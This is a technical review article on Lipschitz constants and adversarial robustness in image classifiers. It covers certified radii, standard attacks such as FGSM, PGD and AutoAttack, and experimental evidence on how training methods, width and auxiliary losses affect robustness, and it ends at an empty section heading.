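# Lipschitz constants, adversarial robustness and the effect of auxiliary training losses

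## What a Lipschitz constant, an adversarial example and an auxiliary loss are

The Lipschitz constant of a function measures how much its output can change for a given change in its input. A neural network that classifies images is a function that takes pixel values and returns one score, or logit, for each class; it predicts the class with the highest logit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes almost invisible to the eye could make accurate image classifiers err, and they looked for the cause in the Lipschitz constants of the networks' layers. Researchers have argued since then about how much the constant explains. The argument is also relevant to the common practice of adding a second loss to the classification loss during training, which changes weights that the classifier uses.

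### The constant of a function and of a network

For a function f of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L × |u − v|

for every pair of inputs u and v. In terms of the graph, no straight line through two of its points is steeper than L. The function 3x has the constant 3, and |x| has the constant 1 in spite of its corner at zero. The function x² has no finite constant on the whole number line, because it grows steeper without limit. Between 0.9 and 1.1, however, its slope never exceeds 2.2, and on that interval 2.2 is its constant.

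A global Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, while a local constant covers only a small ball around one input and varies from input to input. The local constant around a photograph is enough to bound the effect of small changes to it. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a network's gradients near an input may be significantly smaller than its global constant. Some networks have only local constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that dot-product self-attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind language models, has no finite global constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

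A network has many inputs and usually many outputs, so the absolute values give way to norms, which measure the length of a vector:

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L × ‖u − v‖.

The literature mostly uses two norms. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, which for an image is a pixel value. A value of L means little without the input norm, because the same function can have a different constant under each. A linear example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values in a small image of a handwritten digit, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the score rises most when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. That increase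 is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 7.84ε, so the constant is 7.84 with respect to l∞. With respect to l2, it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, 0.01 × √784 = 0.28.

An l2 guarantee can be converted to an l∞ guarantee, but it then covers a smaller distance, because in d dimensions a change of l∞ size ε can have an l2 size of up to ε√d. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which used only a modest number of input features, an l∞ change of 0.05 could reach an l2 size of about 0.19 to 0.26, so guarantees that held up to l2 distances of 0.05 or 0.15 did not fully cover it. The gap is far wider for images, which have thousands of pixels.

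For a differentiable function with a single output, on a convex domain, the l2 constant equals the largest length of the gradient. By the mean value theorem, some point on the straight line between u and v has a gradient whose dot product with v − u is exactly f(v) − f(u). This product cannot exceed the gradient's length times the distance between u and v, so the largest gradient length is a valid L. No smaller L is valid, because a very short step along the steepest gradient changes f at that rate. The domain must be convex so that the line stays inside it. On a horseshoe-shaped domain, a function could rise gently from one tip to the other and take very different values at the two tips, even though they are close together. For the l∞ input norm, the same reasoning holds with the sum of the gradient's absolute entries in place of its length, which is how the 7.84 was obtained. Networks with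 corners in their graphs need a generalised gradient, but the same principle holds.

### Composition, spectral norms and the product bound

In a plain feedforward network, each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. If one layer can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together can enlarge it by at most L₁ × L₂. The product of all the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which may be smaller.

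Szegedy and colleagues worked this out for the common ReLU layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector and replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the same vector to two inputs leaves their difference unchanged. Replacing negative numbers with zero never pushes two vectors further apart. All the stretching comes from W, and the most that W can stretch any vector is its spectral norm, written ‖W‖, which equals its largest singular value. In two dimensions, W turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the spectral norm is half the length of the ellipse's long axis. A convolutional layer, the standard building block for images, is also a linear operation and has a spectral norm in the same sense. For a network of n such layers this gives the product bound:

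L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖.

The product bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. For example, a network might have two layers with two units each, where W₁ has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and W₂ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). Each matrix only rescales the axes, so its spectral norm is its largest entry, which is 3 for W₁ and 2 for W₂, and the product bound is 6. With a ReLU between the layers, the true constant is 3, because W₁ stretches only the first coordinate and W₂ stretches only the second. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives a simpler example, a small ReLU network that computes |x|. The function's constant is 1, but the layer-by-layer bound is 2.

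Szegedy and colleagues also computed spectral norms for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. The norms ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives an upper bound of roughly 790,000 on the Lipschitz constant, even without the network's normalisation layers. For deep networks this bound is often much too loose, and computing the constant exactly is hard.

ReLU's Lipschitz constant of 1 is convenient, but not every component shares it. Luo and colleagues list constants of 1 for tanh, ¼ for the sigmoid function and about 1.13 for GELU, another popular activation. They also correct earlier papers that gave softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, a constant of 1; its l2 constant is ½. A skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, has a bound of 1 plus the block's constant.

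### Adversarial examples and how researchers test for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by no more than a set amount, to make the classifier err. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it formally. Given a norm, a size ε and an input x that the classifier gets right, an adversarial example is any valid input z whose distance from x in that norm is at most ε and that the classifier assigns to another class. The norm, ε and the range of valid inputs make up the threat model, and a claim of robustness holds only for the threat model under which it was made.

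The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The network had a test error of 1.54%, but adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the same network.

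An input's logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and it partly determines how close the input is to an error. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and an attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero. Attacks usually use the input gradient, which is the derivative of a score or loss with respect to the input. Three attacks recur throughout the literature.

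The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. FGSM is the strongest possible l∞ attack on a linear two-class model, but only an approximation of the strongest attack on a deep network, though one that takes little compute.

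Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind, moving the result back to the nearest permitted input after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points around each image and found that the losses it reached were close together, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They also trained networks on the inputs that PGD produces, a method called adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

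AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes with two other kinds of attack, FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack. In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses it for its rankings.

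Such a battery is needed largely because of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead attacks and make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The model's logits were so large that the gradient of its loss was zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD without a useful gradient. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change any prediction, but it let PGD find many more adversarial examples.

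Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. It never underestimates the model's robustness but can overestimate it, because an attack may miss an adversarial example that exists. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. An input's certified radius is a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same. It grows with the logit margin and, in Lipschitz-based methods, shrinks as the Lipschitz constant rises. Papers commonly report certified accuracy at several radii. *LDLT ℒ-Lipschitz Network* (2025), for example, reports it at 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255. For a given norm and perturbation size, the true share of inputs that are classified correctly and have no adversarial example lies between certified and robust accuracy,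 which can differ considerably.

### Auxiliary losses and shared weights

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. An auxiliary loss is an additional loss that serves another aim. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes auxiliary learning as the special case of multi-task learning in which one task matters in itself and the others support it. For example, *Privileged Anatomical and Protocol Discrimination in Trackerless 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction* (2023) trains a network to reconstruct a volume from ultrasound images and also to distinguish between anatomies and between scanning protocols.

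*Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018) describes the usual architecture. The early layers form a shared encoder e, which turns an input x into a list of features e(x). After it the network branches into heads, each of which serves one loss only. With a classification head h and an auxiliary head a, the classifier is h(e(x)), the auxiliary output is a(e(x)), and training minimises

total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss,

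where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the auxiliary part. More elaborate schemes exist, among them *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* (2020), in which a second network learns how to form the auxiliary term, but the sum of a main and an auxiliary part remains.

By the chain rule, the classification head's gradient comes only from the main loss, and the auxiliary head's only from the auxiliary loss. The encoder's gradient is the main loss's gradient plus λ times the auxiliary loss's gradient. *Auxiliary Learning for Deep Multi-task Learning* (2019) gives this extra term for its own version of the architecture and states that the main network does not need the auxiliary module after training. An engineer can therefore delete the auxiliary head before deploying the classifier, but its effect on the encoder's weights remains.

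That influence can worsen performance on the main task, an effect called negative transfer. The ultrasound paper mentions one remedy, changing the ratio of shared to separate weights. If the branches split early, the auxiliary loss affects fewer of the classifier's layers, and if they share no weights, it affects none. Negative transfer in this sense concerns performance on ordinary inputs, so a network could suffer it without becoming less robust, or become less robust without it.

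An added loss may also have no head of its own. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds a weighted penalty to the classification loss specifically to keep the Lipschitz constant near a target. The penalty stays active until the end of training if the target is strict, but becomes inactive if it is generous. We therefore can't tell whether the constant will rise or fall just from the form "main loss plus λ times something else".

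### Four constants and two claims

The phrase "the network's Lipschitz constant" can refer to four different functions here, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The encoder has its own Lipschitz constant, for the map from inputs to features. The constant of the whole classifier, from inputs to logits, is at most the encoder's constant times the head's. For example, if the encoder multiplies everything by 10 and the head multiplies everything by 0.1, the classifier's constant is 1. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025), which places a robust auto-encoder in front of an existing model, likewise treats the constants of its encoder and decoder separately.

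A classifier's prediction depends only on the differences between its logits, and each difference has its own Lipschitz constant. If the vector of logits changes by at most L per unit of input change, the difference between two logits changes by at most √2 × L. The worst case is when one logit rises exactly as fast as the other falls. The √2 in the certificates presented in the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) comes from this bound. The actual constant of a difference can be much lower. For example, if a network added the same steep function of the input to all its logits, the classifier's constant would rise sharply, but the differences would stay the same and no prediction would change. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) therefore uses a separate constant for each pair of logits, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states its robustness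 guarantee with one constant per margin.

The loss is also a function of the input. *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (2020) shows that its sensitivity to an attack is at most the Lipschitz constant of the loss function times that of the network, and *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) cites a similar bound. This is only an upper bound, so a small loss gradient does not imply that the network has a small constant. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is almost flat wherever the classifier is very confident and correct, so its input gradient can be tiny at a point where the logits are steep. The masked CIFAR-10 model had a vanishing loss gradient that gave it no protection.

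The first of the two claims is that raising a classifier's Lipschitz constant makes it more vulnerable to adversarial examples. The claim is usually stated in reverse. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), for example, describes networks with smaller constants as "expected to be more robust against adversarial attacks". Szegedy and colleagues had earlier been more cautious about the bounds they computed, writing that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large ones do not automatically mean that any exist.

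The second claim is that an auxiliary loss acting on the shared encoder can raise the constant. This is modest, since a single network in which it happens would prove it. Practitioners also need to know whether it happens with the losses and values of λ that people use. The auxiliary loss adds a gradient term that changes the encoder's weights, but that alone doesn't show whether the constant rises or falls.

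Together, the two claims imply that auxiliary losses make classifiers easier to attack only if both concern the same Lipschitz constant. An auxiliary loss acts directly on the encoder, but the prediction depends on differences between logits. The classification head, which computes the logits from the encoder's output, trains at the same time as the encoder and may shrink distances that the encoder has stretched.

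## The case that a larger constant means weaker robustness

The claim goes back to the spectral norms that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet. The five convolutional layers had norms of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers after them had norms of 3.12, 4 and 4. Every norm exceeds 1, so every layer may enlarge a difference between two images, including the first, which takes the pixels as input.

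Szegedy and colleagues concluded that instability can begin in the first convolutional layer and that the norms were consistent with the adversarial examples they had found. They did not conclude that the norms caused those examples, because an upper bound only limits how severe the instability could be. They also noted that the norms do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In one test, changes designed for one digit classifier and enlarged to 0.1 per pixel caused 43% errors in a classifier trained on entirely different images, while random noise of the same size caused 2.7%. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, though the benefit they mentioned was better generalisation.

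### The certified radius

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned the idea into a theorem about a single input. Suppose a classifier assigns the input x to class c, and let j be any other class. The difference between their logits, g_j = f_c − f_j, is positive at x, and the prediction can change to j only if g_j falls to zero. Let L_j(R) be the local Lipschitz constant of g_j within a ball of radius R around x. By the definition of the constant, any change δ of size at most R satisfies

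g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j(R) × ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g_j(x) / L_j(R). An attacker can aim for whichever class is easiest to reach, so the guarantee has to use the smallest of these ratios. It also cannot extend beyond R, because L_j(R) covers only that ball. The certified radius is therefore

r = min( R, the smallest value of g_j(x) / L_j(R) over all j ).

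Every choice of R gives a valid guarantee. A larger ball raises the cap but may include steeper parts of the function, so Hein and Andriushchenko used binary search to find the best R. Their theorem holds for l2, l∞ and other lp norms, provided that the constant measures gradients in the corresponding dual norm.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so r is exactly the distance to the nearest decision boundary. If the constant is larger and the margin is the same, the nearest adversarial example is always closer. For other classifiers, the theorem guarantees only that no adversarial example exists within distance r.

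Suppose an input has a logit margin of 3, and the difference between the correct logit and its closest rival has a local constant of 6. If no other class is easier to reach, the certified radius is 3/6 = 0.5. An attack of size 0.25 can lower the margin by at most 1.5, so it fails. If the constant rises to 24 while the margin stays at 3, the radius shrinks to 0.125. An attack of size 0.25 could then lower the margin by as much as 6, so the theorem no longer guarantees that it fails.

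Losing the guarantee does not prove that an attack exists. A constant of 24 means only that the logit difference changes that fast somewhere in the ball. It might fall at that rate over a distance of 0.05 and then level off, which would take 1.2 off the margin and leave the prediction unchanged. The example also depends on the margin staying fixed. If the margin quadrupled along with the constant, as it would if someone multiplied all the logits by four, the radius would return to 0.5.

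Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave a condition that needs only one constant for the whole network. If L is an upper bound on the l2 constant of the map from the input to the vector of logits, then a change δ cannot alter a correct prediction as long as

margin > √2 × L × ‖δ‖.

As before, the √2 comes from the worst case, in which one logit falls as fast as another rises. If the logit vector moves by a distance D, the correct logit can drop by D/√2 while its rival rises by D/√2, which lowers the margin by √2 × D. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) gives the factor for a general l_p norm as 2^((p−1)/p). For l∞ it is 2, because both logits can move by the full distance D. With a margin of 3 and a network constant of 6, the l2 radius is only about 0.35. The earlier figure of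 0.5 used a constant of 6 for the logit difference itself, which doesn't need the √2.

A second condition from Tsuzuku and colleagues applies when the last layer is linear. It replaces √2 × L with the constant of all the earlier layers multiplied by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. When the classification head is a single linear layer, the earlier layers are the shared encoder. If an auxiliary loss doubled the encoder's constant while the head's weights and the margins stayed the same, the radius this condition certifies would halve.

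These guarantees weaken as the constant used to compute them grows. With AlexNet's product bound of about 790,000, an image with a margin of 10 would have a certified l2 radius of about 0.000009. Changing a single pixel by one of its 255 brightness steps is a much larger perturbation, about 0.004.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the slack comes from in a small network for 28 × 28 images, trained without regularisation. Most of it came from the upper bound on the constant, which was 39.9 times the global constant they estimated from the steepest gradients they could find. The estimated global constant was only 1.13 times the local one. The smallest adversarial change they found was 1.82 times the size that the margin and the estimated local constant would guarantee, so that calculation predicted the distance to an adversarial example to within a factor of two. These are estimates, because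 a search can miss both a steeper gradient and a closer adversarial example.

Hein and Andriushchenko had another reason to prefer local constants. An ideal robust classifier would be almost flat around the images of each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes, so its global constant would be large even though no image lies near the sharp changes. In their networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, bounding the local constant instead of the global one gave guarantees up to eight times better. The claim that a larger constant means weaker robustness is therefore strongest for the local constant of the logit differences, with the margin held fixed.

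### Whether the task allows a small constant

A small local Lipschitz constant would be of little use if accurate classification required a steep function. For example, if two images from different classes were almost identical, any classifier that got both right would have to change its answer over a tiny distance.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this in four image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs). For each dataset, they measured the l∞ distance between the closest pairs of images with different labels and compared it with the attack size ε that researchers commonly use on that dataset.

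| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Attack size ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images because they were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had a handful of similar cases. A classifier that is robust to perturbations of size ε can exist if different classes are at least 2ε apart. All four datasets meet this condition, and even in SVHN the gap is about three times ε.

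Yang and colleagues then proved that such a gap allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose every two classes are at least 2r apart. For each class, let the score of an input be its distance from the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and let the classifier choose the class with the lowest score. Moving the input by d changes each of these distances by at most d, so every score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An image scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. A change smaller than r keeps the first score below 1 and the others above 1, so it cannot alter the prediction.

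This proof concerns an idealised function that has access to every possible member of each class, and it does not guarantee that ordinary training would find such a function. The measurements also cover only particular datasets. Still, the result makes it less plausible that networks are steep out of necessity, because the distances between classes in these datasets do not force a classifier to have a large constant around the images.

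### Measured constants across training methods

Yang and colleagues also trained networks in several ways and compared their local Lipschitz constants with their robust accuracy. For each test image, they searched the l∞ ball of size ε for the point that maximised the change in the network's output relative to the change in the input, then averaged this ratio over the images. They measured robust accuracy using a ten-step PGD attack with the same ε.

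They used five methods besides ordinary training. Gradient regularisation penalises large input gradients, and locally linear regularisation pushes the network to be linear around each image. Adversarial training and robust self-training both train on attacked images, but robust self-training also keeps a loss on the original images. TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by β, on the difference between the outputs for an image and its attacked version. The table below gives some of the results.

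| Training method | CIFAR-10: measured constant | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet: measured constant | Restricted ImageNet: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 0.00% | 32,229 | 7.89% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.68 | 22.05% | 4,796 | 52.62% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 21.32% | 887 | 62.14% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 43.51% | 288 | 82.25% |
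| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 43.66% | 2,145 | 79.90% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 48.58% | 201 | 82.13% |

On both datasets, ordinary training gave by far the largest constant and the lowest robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe the two quantities as "mostly correlated", but on CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 produced almost the same constant, while the TRADES network had twice the robust accuracy. The measured constant separates ordinary networks from robust ones far better than it ranks the robust ones. Across all ten CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between constant and robust accuracy is about −0.68, but it is only about −0.11 among the seven trained with adversarial training, robust self-training or TRADES.

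The methods compared also differ in many ways, and several train directly on attacked images, so a low constant could be a by-product of whatever makes those networks robust.

A better-controlled comparison appears later in the same paper. Yang and colleagues trained networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10 using ordinary training, adversarial training, robust self-training and two settings of TRADES, each with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training. This gives ten pairs of networks that differ only in the use of dropout. In nine of the pairs, the network with the larger constant had lower robust accuracy. In the remaining pair, ordinary training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was zero with and without dropout.

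For example, dropout lowered the constant of the SVHN network trained with TRADES at β = 3 from 10.15 to 4.99, and robust accuracy rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, dropout raised the constant from 26.23 to 31.59, and robust accuracy fell from 43.51% to 43.07%, even though accuracy on ordinary images improved. Some of these changes are small, but the constant and robust accuracy consistently move in opposite directions, which is better evidence than the comparison between methods.

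In both comparisons, the attack and the measurement of the constant follow gradients, so a network with masked gradients could appear flatter and more robust than it is. Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a second attack, so gradient masking is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

### Attack directions and singular vectors

If a large local constant makes attacks easier, successful attacks should move inputs in the directions that the network stretches most. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) tested this prediction.

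Their analysis uses the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input value. A ReLU network is linear in any region where the same units remain active, so a change δ to the input within that region changes the output by exactly J(x)δ. The largest singular value of J(x) is the most the network can stretch a small l2 change at x, and the dominant singular vector is the input direction that is stretched the most.

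A standard way to find that direction is the power method. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by J(x) and then by the transpose of J(x), rescales the result and repeats. With each round the vector turns further towards the dominant singular vector. PGD does something very similar. Each step runs the input forward through the network and then runs a gradient backward, and the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of the Jacobian. Roth and colleagues proved that adversarial training with PGD is equivalent to penalising the stretching power of the Jacobian at the training inputs, under three conditions:

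- the whole attack ball lies within one linear region;
- the attack's step size tends to infinity, with each step followed by a return to the ball;
- the attack maximises the distance between the logits of the original and the changed input, instead of the usual cross-entropy loss.

Real attacks do not meet these conditions exactly, but Roth and colleagues found that the equivalence held approximately wherever the Jacobian stayed roughly constant. They also found that in adversarially trained networks this region extended to the attack sizes used in training.

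They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by several methods, then calculated the singular values of the Jacobian of all the layers before the last one, at 200 random test images and their attacked versions. For every training method, the adversarial changes aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors and less with vectors that had smaller singular values. Adversarial training made the singular values much smaller. In a classifier whose head is a single linear layer, the layers before the head are the ones an auxiliary loss can change.

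Roth and colleagues also trained networks with a direct penalty on the largest singular value at each training image, because alignment alone does not show that reducing this value would help. They set the strength of the penalty so that accuracy on ordinary images matched that of the adversarially trained network. The two networks were then equally robust to attack and far more robust than the ordinary one. The same held for a larger architecture, a Wide ResNet. This is close to a direct test of the claim, because the penalty targets the local constant. But the penalised networks were also much more linear around the images, so the constant was not the only thing that changed.

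In the same experiments, penalizing the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which lowers the product bound, had almost no effect on the singular values around the images and did little for robustness. Roth and colleagues expected this because such a penalty can act mostly on parts of the input space that contain no images. Their results support the claim for local constants but not for the product bound.

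### Growth of the constant during training

The constant can grow without an auxiliary loss. Abuduweili and Liu trained plain fully connected networks on MNIST and recorded the constant, the accuracy and the certified accuracy throughout training. They calculated certified accuracy for input changes of up to 1 in the l2 norm, using interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through each layer in turn. In both a two-layer and a four-layer network, the constant grew during training, while certified accuracy rose and then fell.

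The certified radius offers a plausible explanation. A network at the start of training may be fairly flat, but it classifies few images correctly and has small margins. As it learns, its gains in accuracy and margin at first outweigh the growth of the constant. Later, the constant may grow faster than the margins. Abuduweili and Liu suggest only that the growing constant may be responsible for the decline, and they leave the study of margins to future work.

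Their final networks show a similar relationship. At a width of 128 units, the two-layer network had a constant of 76.0 and a certified accuracy of 86.4%, while the four-layer network had a constant of 102.5 and a certified accuracy of 58.2%. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the four-layer network's constant from 102.6 to 40.1 at its strongest setting. Certified accuracy rose from 58.3% to 84.1%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.0%.

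The constant was not the only influence on certified accuracy. Two networks that started training with weights of different sizes ended with nearly equal constants, 99.7 and 102.5, but their certified accuracies were 72.0% and 58.3%. If the reported constants are l2 constants, certifying a radius of 1 at a constant of 76 under the margin condition would also require a margin of about 107. The certificates therefore probably reflect more than that condition. Interval bounds tend to become looser as weights grow, so certified accuracy may fall partly because the bounds fail to prove robustness that the network still has.

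Few other studies examine how the constant develops during training, and Luo and colleagues call this an open problem. They describe a framework from 2025 that models how the random steps of training change each layer's spectral norm and the resulting product bound over time. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) uses such a framework to study the influence of batch size, starting weights and wrong labels, and also describes understanding of this process as incomplete. Because the constant grows in ordinary training too, attributing a large constant to an auxiliary loss requires a comparison network trained for the same time without that loss.

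### Width and the stability of predictions

An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted change alters the prediction. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separates these two properties, which can move in opposite directions. Perturbation stability is the paper's term for the share of inputs whose prediction no permitted change alters, whether or not that prediction is correct. Stability alone doesn't make a network useful, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable.

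The Lipschitz constant is more directly related to stability than to robust accuracy. If the loss has a local constant L around an input, an attack of size ε can raise it by at most εL. The constant does not indicate whether the original prediction was right.

Wu and colleagues used TRADES to train 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with widths from 1 to 10 times that of a base network. The results below are for the usual TRADES penalty weight of 6.

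| Width | Accuracy on ordinary images | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |

Stability fell as the networks became wider. Robust accuracy still rose between widths 1 and 5, because the wider network classified many more unperturbed images correctly. Between widths 5 and 10, accuracy on unperturbed images had little room to improve, and robust accuracy dipped slightly.

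Wu and colleagues tested whether the constant could explain the loss of stability by estimating the local constant of the loss from the largest input gradient in ten attack steps. Wider networks generally had larger values throughout training. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, the length of the loss gradient has an upper bound that grows with the square root of the width. The measurements are stronger evidence here than the theorem, because a growing upper bound does not prove that the gradient itself grows, and the experiment used a different kind of network.

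A stronger penalty made up for the decline. Raising its weight from 6 to 18 increased the widest network's stability from 67.25% to 72.04% and its robust accuracy from 54.18% to 56.43%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 84.90% to 82.21%. The narrowest network reached a robust accuracy of only 48.01% at its own best setting, so the wide network was more robust once training limited its sensitivity.

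Abuduweili and Liu found that width had the opposite effect. In their two-layer MNIST networks, the constant fell from 76.0 to 68.9 as the width grew from 128 to 512 units, and certified accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 87.1%. The two studies differ in architecture, training method and starting weights, and one measured the constant of the loss while the other measured that of the network. In both, however, the networks with larger constants had predictions that were less stable or harder to certify.

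## The case that the constant alone settles little

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 10 makes its Lipschitz constant ten times larger but leaves every prediction unchanged, so the network is exactly as easy to attack as before. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, used this point to argue that the usual explanation of adversarial examples, which relies on the Lipschitz constant, is incomplete. Other researchers have since described networks that are steep but robust, and networks that make mistakes because they are too flat.

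### Rescaling the logits

The certified radius is the logit margin divided by the local constant of the logit difference. Multiplying the logits by any positive number c multiplies both:

(c × margin) / (c × constant) = margin / constant.

With a margin of 3 and a constant of 6, the radius is 3/6, or 0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives 30/60, which is still 0.5. Dividing them by 1,000 would reduce the constant to 0.006 without making the network any safer. The radius changes only if the margin and the constant change by different factors. If the constant rose tenfold and the margin only fivefold, the radius would fall to 15/60, or 0.25.

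Training can produce the same effect by scaling the weights. Galloway and colleagues note that in a ReLU network with l layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the logits by λ to the power l. In an eight-layer network, increasing every weight by a third makes both the logits and the Lipschitz constant about ten times larger.

The local constants that Yang and colleagues reported do not account for margins. If their robust networks also had smaller logits, part of the gap in constants between those networks and the ordinary ones is only a difference in scale. The difference in robustness is still real, because rescaling the logits cannot move a decision boundary.

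Galloway and colleagues also explain why scale matters during training. For a linear classifier with two classes, the score w·x + b equals the length of the weight vector w times the input's signed distance from the decision boundary, and the loss depends on this score. If w is long, the loss is almost zero for every correctly classified image, even one very close to the boundary, so the few misclassified images determine where the boundary goes. If w is short, almost every image contributes to the loss, and the boundary depends on the bulk of both classes. The length of w is the classifier's l2 Lipschitz constant, so penalizing it during training can rotate the boundary, which rescaling a finished network cannot do.

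They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The version that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25. With a penalty on the l2 norm of the weights, and starting weights based on the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, the error rate fell to 59% under attack but rose to 4% on ordinary images.

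Training from random weights with a stronger penalty gave error rates under attack of 64% with the l2 penalty and 43% with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, again with about 4% errors on ordinary images. That sum is the classifier's Lipschitz constant with respect to l∞, the norm that limits FGSM's changes to the image, so the penalty that matched the attack worked better. But even when the classifier was trained with a very strong penalty of this kind, an attacker could reduce it to chance by completely changing a small number of pixels.

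### Larger layer norms in an unchanged function

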